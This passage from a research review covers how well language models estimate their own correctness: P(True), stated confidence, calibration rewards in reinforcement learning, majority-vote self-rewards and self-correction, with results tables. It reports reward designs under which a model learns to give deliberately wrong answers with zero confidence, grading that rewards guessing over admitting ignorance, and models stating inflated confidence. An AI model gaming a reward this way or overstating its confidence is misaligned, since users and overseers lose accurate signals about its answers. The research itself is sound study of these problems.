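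Qwen-7B's results also show that ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked the model's answers far better than the per-token score did, but calibration error rose from 0.166 to 0.239. Someone could use the P(True) scores to decide which answers to look at first, but could not take a score of 0.8 to mean a four in five chance of being right.

### Forecasts made before answering

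A model that can forecast from the question alone whether it will answer correctly can avoid some failed attempts. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to forecast its success on trivia, then tested its forecasts on other tasks. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on supplying the last word of a passage. Training on that task as well raised the last figure to 0.853. On school mathematics problems, which they never used for this training, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when they trained the model to forecast its success on the other four tasks instead of trivia alone.

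Calibration carried over to new tasks less well than ranking did. After training on trivia, the forecasts were too low on most of these tasks, and the broader training made the forecasts for school mathematics too high. The forecasts did rise, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a correct hint for a mathematics problem.

More recent models are still overconfident about longer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task's description. On 100 tasks, the average estimate of GLM-5.2, a large open model, was 13 percentage points above its success rate. The gap was 22 points for one model with 9 billion parameters and 38 for another, Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the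 two smaller models.

On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell further, so each became 2 or 3 points more overconfident.

A model's forecasts of its own success can be informative even in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chances on open conjectures. Its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures on which it later succeeded than for those on which it failed, with an AUROC of 0.714.

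### Stated percentages in newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions required spatial reasoning and another quarter exact calculation. The rest asked for a specific word from a well-known text, or for something the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times.

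Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, although Gemini was right more often, 83% of the time to Claude's 76%. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105, but had the lowest calibration error, 0.053. One person's results may not hold for people in general, but they show that lower accuracy need not mean worse calibration.

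Someone who guesses at random among four options and always gives 25% as their confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models scored worse than this. The comparison is hard on the models because a low score is easier to get when the success rate is far from 50%, as the guesser's is. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191. A constant 67% would have scored about 0.22, so its confidence figures did give some information about individual answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and scored 0.367. A constant 55% would have scored about 0.25, so its users would have done better to ignore its confidence figures and assume 55% for every answer.

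Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test, so a later release date does not guarantee better calibration. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. OpenAI's GPT-5 also did better at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141).

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six later models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial and insurance documents. Most questions required linking facts from several files. In one condition the model had only the relevant documents, and in the other it had to find them in the full collection. Each model answered every question three times in each condition.

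With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. With the full collection, 118 answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.4, and 81% were right. Because the model's confidence is almost always near 98, it is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

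Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. For answers it rated 90 or above, its confidence averaged 94.5 with only the relevant documents, and 95% of the answers were right. With the full collection, its confidence averaged 93.5, and 89% were right. Answers it rated between 80 and 89 were right only about 65% of the time in both conditions, but these groups contained just 20 and 26 answers.

Part of the apparent overconfidence came from the grading. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as a date written in words. The six models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers the grader marked wrong in the full collection. After a provisional regrading, the figure was about half. Many confident mistakes remained, and Sánchez concludes that each claim should come with a "receipt", a pointer to a supporting passage that somebody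 else can check.

A very low success rate can make a model look better calibrated than it is. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and had them report their confidence while writing each proof. An external verifier accepted about 2% of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8, whose calibration error was also about 2%. A model could get that result by giving every proof a confidence near zero, even if it couldn't tell which few were good. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its highest setting, was the more useful prover despite its worse calibration, with 18% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 11%.

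*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts are more consistent with their stated confidence. This makes the confidence easier to use, but the verdict and the confidence can be consistent and still both be wrong.

### Different figures for the same answer

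If all five kinds of confidence measured one underlying quantity, they should broadly agree. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on the same 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The first was a percentage that the model stated along with its answer. The second was a version of P(True) in which the model wrote a number in a second run, because the researchers had no access to token probabilities. The third was the answer's agreement with three further answers.

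| Kind of confidence | DeepSeek: AUROC | DeepSeek: calibration error | Sonnet: AUROC | Sonnet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

The simplest method did very well. DeepSeek's P(True) was too low, averaging 0.78 when 91% of the answers were right. But the models made only nine and eight mistakes, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

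Agreement was clearly weaker. With three further answers, it can take only four values, so many right and wrong answers get the same one. All three further answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. They shared the model's misconceptions, so they were far from independent checks.

Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, either paraphrasing it or asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The rewording changed the confidence figures by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. It also moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8, so a user who accepted everything above the cut-off would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

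The language of the instructions can matter even more in a single case. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers, with the instructions in each of six languages. One correct answer in French got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instructions were in English or French, but less than 0.001 when they were in Chinese or Hindi, even though the question and answer were the same.

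Such reversals largely disappear in the averages, where AUROC differed by at most 0.02 and calibration error by at most 0.04 across the six languages. The language of the instructions therefore matters little when ranking thousands of answers, but it can matter when judging a single one. Part of the effect may come from the design, because the models had to reply "True" or "False" in English whatever the language of the instructions. Calibration was poor overall, with average errors between 0.27 and 0.37 on the three sets of questions.

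According to *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranks answers well but hardly changes when the user asks again or agrees. It changes mainly when a rival answer contradicts the first. This is close to Kumārila's rule that agreement adds nothing to a cognition and only contradiction counts. Ignoring agreement is reasonable here, since a user who merely agrees may know no more than the model. In one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence by contrast changed as the conversation went on, whether or not there was new evidence.

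### Whether a model has special access to its own correctness

People can often tell that they are guessing when an observer can't. If a model had similar special access to its own state, it should predict its own successes better than another equally capable model can predict them. Otherwise, its confidence may only reflect how hard the question is, which another model can estimate just as well.

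Kadavath and colleagues saw this difficulty and compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's. The effect was small, and later researchers have tested for it more carefully.

Xiao and colleagues trained two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict both their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. When the predictor could see the model's answer, Qwen judged both models more accurately than Llama did. Qwen also answered more of the questions correctly, 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%, and a predictor that can answer a question correctly can recognize a wrong answer from either model.

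To remove this advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Neither model was noticeably better at predicting itself. These two percentages are weak evidence, though, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

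Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read a question and trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the model would answer correctly. They trained a second classifier to make the same prediction from the activity of a different model reading the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

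On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity was usually no better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. But any two models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics. Signs that one would fail were therefore usually signs that the other would too, which could hide any special access a model had to its own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activity predicted its correctness better by about 5% for facts, but still had no advantage for mathematics.

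This is good evidence that models have some private information about what they can recall. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because on these questions anything the other model's activity reveals about its own success is misleading, which handicaps the second classifier. The same handicap applied to the mathematics problems, which makes the lack of any advantage there more informative. A model may have some trace of whether it has stored a particular fact, but apparently has nothing similar for whether a calculation will come out right.

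A record of past successes and failures seems to matter more than a model's special access to itself for predicting which answers are right. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It then ranked the answers of Llama3-70B, a much larger model, with an AUROC of 0.849, while Llama's own P(True) reached only 0.584. That comparison favours Qwen, because Llama had no such training. A fairer comparison is between two copies of Qwen3-8B judging Qwen3-8B's own answers. The copy trained only on those answers reached 0.835, and the copy trained on all eight models' answers reached 0.867.

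The advantage shrinks when the model being judged is already good at judging itself. For Qwen3-32B, whose answers were not in the training data, the small model's AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own P(True). The small model also adapted more easily to new models than to new kinds of question. Its calibration error stayed below 0.03 for models it had never seen, without the adjustment it needed on the new trivia questions.

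## Training on outside grades and on the model's own confidence

Developers can use graded answers to train a model as well as to correct its confidence afterwards. Training usually starts with pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model. Later training turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from an outside check, such as a program that compares an answer with a known solution, or from the model itself, such as a reward for answers it gives often.

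### What pretraining does for calibration

Pretraining scores each prediction by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a phrase continues with "Canberra" in 80% of texts and with something else in the rest. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of q has an average loss of

−0.8 × ln q − 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.50 when q is 0.8, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 0.93 when q is 0.99. It is lowest when the model matches the real frequency, and exaggeration raises it a lot. But that frequency is how often people write something, so if most authors repeat a misconception, log loss rewards the model for giving the misconception a high probability.

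*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training should produce at least rough calibration. The argument concerns all the texts to which a model gives more than some fixed probability. If their total probability under the model exceeds their real share, scaling these probabilities down a little would reduce the loss. Training should make such an easy improvement, so little mismatch should remain. This calibration is weak, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has it.

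The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its success rates, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Later work has found that rewarding only correct answers also harms calibration, but that pretraining does not calibrate every kind of confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, its calibration error was 0.53 before any reinforcement learning.

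Rewarding correct answers reduced that error to 0.37, but this doesn't show that the model had become better at judging its own answers. It was now right 63% of the time, and a model with that accuracy that always claims to be certain has an error of exactly 0.37. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in the newer Qwen3-8B, from 0.47 to 0.52, on kinds of question outside its training.

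### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They compare answering a question with judging whether a proposed answer is valid. In the judging task, half of the items are valid answers drawn from real text and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities do the judging: an answer passes if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid answers, then

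error rate in answering ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V ÷ E − δ

Here δ is the mismatch described above, measured at the cut-off of 1 ÷ E.

Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of people it knows nothing about, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. For each person, one date is valid and 364 are errors. Every date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about every valid date, so its error rate is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

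The factor of 2 comes from how the judging task is built. Half of the test items are errors, all equally likely, so each error makes up 1 ÷ 2E of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E, so the model produces that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge can also wrongly reject valid answers that fall below this cut-off. A calibrated model gives the answers below the cut-off about the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can hold only a little of it, at most V ÷ E in total, so the rest goes to errors.

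For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to a rule of thumb that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had reached in a simpler form in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of facts seen once to estimate how much a sample has missed altogether. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

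A finished assistant can still avoid errors. For example, a program makes none if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ is large because it does not imitate its training text. But its confidence can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, since it can be certain of every answer it gives and right about all of them.

### Grading that rewards guessing

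Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave a little. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so guessing can spread even if nobody intends it.

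*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of obscure factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although most people would rather rely on GPT-5-mini. Under instructions that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

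Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which is a misprint.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 75% it expects nothing either way, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6.

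| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The rule requires more confidence when a mistake costs more, as Jayanta did for expensive rituals.

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on 4,326 factual questions in February 2026 to see what such scoring would encourage. They compared the models' plain answers with their answers under a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

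| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with precaution | Score with announced penalty of 1, plain | The same, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution for all four models, while one who used the announced penalty would adopt it for all four. Announcing the penalty also helped by itself. Without the announcement, GPT-5's plain answers would have scored only 0.05 under the same penalty.

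The experiment is good evidence about which methods a scoring rule favours, but it involved no training. It also showed that the rule works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right fairly well. With penalties of 3 and 9, the plain answers of all four models scored below zero, so each model would have scored higher by never answering.

### Why a calibration reward works

Damani and colleagues train the confidence figure directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

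reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. It might seem that a model could do well here by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. A short calculation shows that this does not pay.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected squared gap is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Subtracting it from p, the expected value of c, gives

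expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if it reports 70% confidence, 0.45 if it reports 50%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. A model that reports q = p therefore has an expected reward of p², which is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer and grows with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

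The balance between the two terms matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out in general which rewards encourage deliberate errors. If the squared gap counts double, an honest model expects p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below one half, and it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. With log loss in place of the squared gap, the same happens below about 65%. Tan and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions from which they had sometimes removed the relevant documents. The table gives its accuracy:

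| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared gap, with nothing for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The third row fits the theory well, because the loss is proportionally greatest on the hard questions, where honest answers bring the lowest reward. Some of these models eventually replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. It is harder to predict whether a model will learn to use the loophole during training. Doubling the squared gap barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost nothing on another.

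Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward of the safe kind is, apart from a fixed bonus for being right, a mixture of Kalai's threshold rules. Suppose a model that states confidence q must answer at every threshold below q and decline at every threshold above it. Its average score, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t, is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. A threshold rule tests whether a model's stated confidence is on the same side of one threshold as its actual chance of being right, and the calibration reward tests this for all thresholds together.

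### What calibration rewards achieve

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the questions that require combining several paragraphs. They had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of these questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
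| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy. But the separate model did about as well with the same grades. On mathematics it had the same calibration error, 0.10, and a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from having graded answers, and less from having the model report on itself. Merely telling the model trained on correctness to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the original questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

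An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. After this training, models could also give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the remaining trouble to the confidence figures a model uses before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. The models used a few high figures for right and wrong answers alike. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually tries, and in a simplified version of the training

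push towards a figure = its probability × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If a model reports a confidence of 0.3 only once in a thousand answers, training pushes it only slightly towards 0.3, even when that would be the right figure. The model tends to learn which of its usual high figures fits best on average. After training with the calibration reward, Qwen3-8B was 39% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

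In one training run, Wang and colleagues saw calibration error fall while AUROC stayed flat. But in their final tests, on eight sets of mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.82 after training with the calibration reward, compared with 0.72 for the original model. The narrow range of starting figures slows learning but does not prevent it.

Their remedy is a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own grade. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target across all 50 equals the success rate of 0.4. They then select examples so that all levels of confidence appear equally often. The model learns confidence from all the selected examples but learns reasoning only from the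 right ones. Adding this stage reduced calibration error after the same reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds of question. It also improved AUROC and the results of four other training methods.

Another method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and combines this with its confidence in the answer. Like the other methods, it depends on somebody knowing which training answers are right, so any grading mistakes will distort the confidence the model learns.

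### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Known answers are expensive or unavailable for many questions, so researchers have tried to train models without them. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer a question many times. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. A related method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. Other methods reward low entropy, which works in much the same way because entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread.

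Suppose that a model answers a question ten times. Six answers share the same mistake, three are right, and one makes a different mistake. The majority rule rewards the six. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each round of training doubles the weight of rewarded answers relative to the others:

| Round | Shared mistake, majority reward | Right answer, majority reward | Right answer, outside grade |
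|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% | 46% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% | 63% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 77% |

Measured by agreement among the answers, confidence rises from 60% to 92% as the right answer almost disappears. The entropy of the answers falls from 0.90 to 0.31, so a reward for low entropy would increase. Once all ten answers agree, they all earn the same reward. The common training methods compare answers within a group, so they then have no differences to learn from, and the model, like the coin dealer, has never learned which ones are false.

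If the six answers had been right, training would have raised the success rate from 60% to 92% by the same arithmetic. This explains why the early results were good. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can do better than the majority votes it learned from, and nearly as well as one trained on the true answers to the same questions. One plausible reason is that a wrong majority can still give mostly correct rewards. If a wrong answer wins with two votes out of ten and the other eight answers are all wrong in different ways, those eight correctly get a reward of zero.

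How well a model can learn from its own most common answer depends on how often that answer is right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the most common answer may reflect a systematic error. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the majority is strong, and otherwise ruling out unlikely answers. This should help when the model's answers vary widely, but not when it gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten.

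The broadest evidence comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which compares many rewards that a model generates for itself. Despite their different designs, all of them strengthened preferences the model already had. The model improved quickly if it was initially more confident in its correct answers, but every method eventually collapsed, whatever settings the researchers chose. They conclude that such training can draw out what a model already knows but cannot keep adding new abilities. How soon a model collapses also indicates how well it would respond to reinforcement learning in general.

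This is strong evidence against relying on self-generated rewards indefinitely, though short periods of training on suitable questions may still work. Nobody yet has a good way to tell in advance which questions are suitable. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still said that better methods were hard to design without a formal account of when such rewards can be trusted. A more direct solution is to bring back an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how checking answers with a tool can stop a popular mistake from winning the vote.

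### Whether errors can be detected from correct examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector trained only on true statements cannot, in general, learn to recognise falsehoods. Such training would be useful when labels are scarce, because true statements are plentiful. The proof assumes a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce a given statement. To succeed, it must settle, after some finite time, on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

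A street with numbered houses shows the difficulty. The street may end after any number of houses or go on forever, and the model's output is that every number has a house. The detector receives only the numbers of real houses. If it receives nothing above 10 for a long time, it must eventually label the model wrong, because the street may end there. Then number 11 arrives, and after another long wait, number 12. On an endless street, where the model is right, the detector can be made to repeat this mistake forever. A detector that never labeled the model wrong would fail on every street that ends.

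Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible only when the detector could also work out which world is real, which was already known to be impossible for most collections of worlds. Their example is poorly chosen, although the theorem does not depend on it. They say that no detector can succeed when the true statements are the multiples of some whole number. But the smallest multiple is the number itself, so a detector that keeps track of the smallest number it has seen will eventually identify the real world.

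Labelled errors reverse the result. If the detector eventually sees every statement with a correct label, it only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. In the street example, one report that there is no number 12 is enough to decide the question. In Kumārila's terms, a detector that sees only true statements never receives a cognition that overrides one of the model's claims.

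Several assumptions limit what the theorems mean in practice:

- Every statement is clearly true or false, and the examples and labels contain no mistakes.
- The model produces statements without being asked a question.
- The detector has unlimited computing power and unlimited time, and need not know when it has reached the right verdict.
- It must succeed in every possible world on the list, whatever order the examples come in.
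- Its verdict is about whether the model ever produces a falsehood, not about whether a particular answer is false.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that most of these simplifications make the detector's task easier, which makes its failure more significant. They are right about the unlimited time and the perfect examples. But requiring the detector to eventually be perfect in every world makes its task much harder than the one most users face. A detector that catches 90% of errors would be very useful, and the theorem does not rule it out. The positive result is just as far from practice, since nobody can label every statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors would be enough and what happens when some labels are wrong. The guarantee does not cover majority voting, which also labels some answers as errors, because those labels come from the model and repeat its mistakes.

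## Models checking their own answers and each other's

Majority voting counts a model's answers without examining any of them. A model can also read through its answer, look for mistakes and write a new version. Researchers call this self-correction, and the usual loop has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It reviews the answer and writes a critique.
3. It answers again with the critique in the prompt, and may then go back to step two.

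In this loop the check changes the answer, so a bad check can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a self-check such as P(True) only attaches a number to the answer.

### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a share a of a model's first answers are right. Revision spoils a share h of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, so

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

If a model starts with accuracy a, and revision corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction h of its right ones, accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r is greater than ah. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, let a = 0.8, r = 0.2 and h = 0.06. Revision corrects 40 of the 200 wrong answers but spoils 48 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy falls to 0.792. It falls even though r is more than three times h, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

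The condition can also be written as r ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a), where the right-hand side is the starting odds of a correct answer. At 50% accuracy, r must be larger than h; at 80%, more than four times as large; and at 95%, more than nineteen times. A moderately good reviser can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions but lower it on easy ones.

If the two rates stay the same each round, accuracy approaches r ÷ (r + h), wherever it started. With the figures above, that is 77%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 57% after one round, while the model at 80% keeps falling towards 77%.

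### Early results without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this loop with no information from outside the model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one revision | After two |
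|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K because it started with 191 of 200 answers right (95.5%). To break even, it would have had to correct wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Its score fell to 178.

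GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA needs another explanation. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, and that asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them. Umbeka's advice not to doubt a definite cognition without a specific reason would have helped GPT-3.5 here.

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This makes h zero, because the model never revises a right answer. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but a model can score well this way just by guessing a new option each time until it is told it is correct.

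A poor first prompt also produced false gains. For a constrained writing task, an earlier paper had stated some requirements only in the request for feedback. When Huang and colleagues stated all the requirements in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision with the earlier paper's prompt lowered the score to 75.1.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's critiques of its own work with a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct solution and nothing else. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds:

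- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

The loop could run for up to 15 rounds. The last column gives the results when GPT-4 received the original question up to 15 times, with no feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

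| Task | GPT-4 alone | With its own critique | Program says right or wrong | Repeated attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

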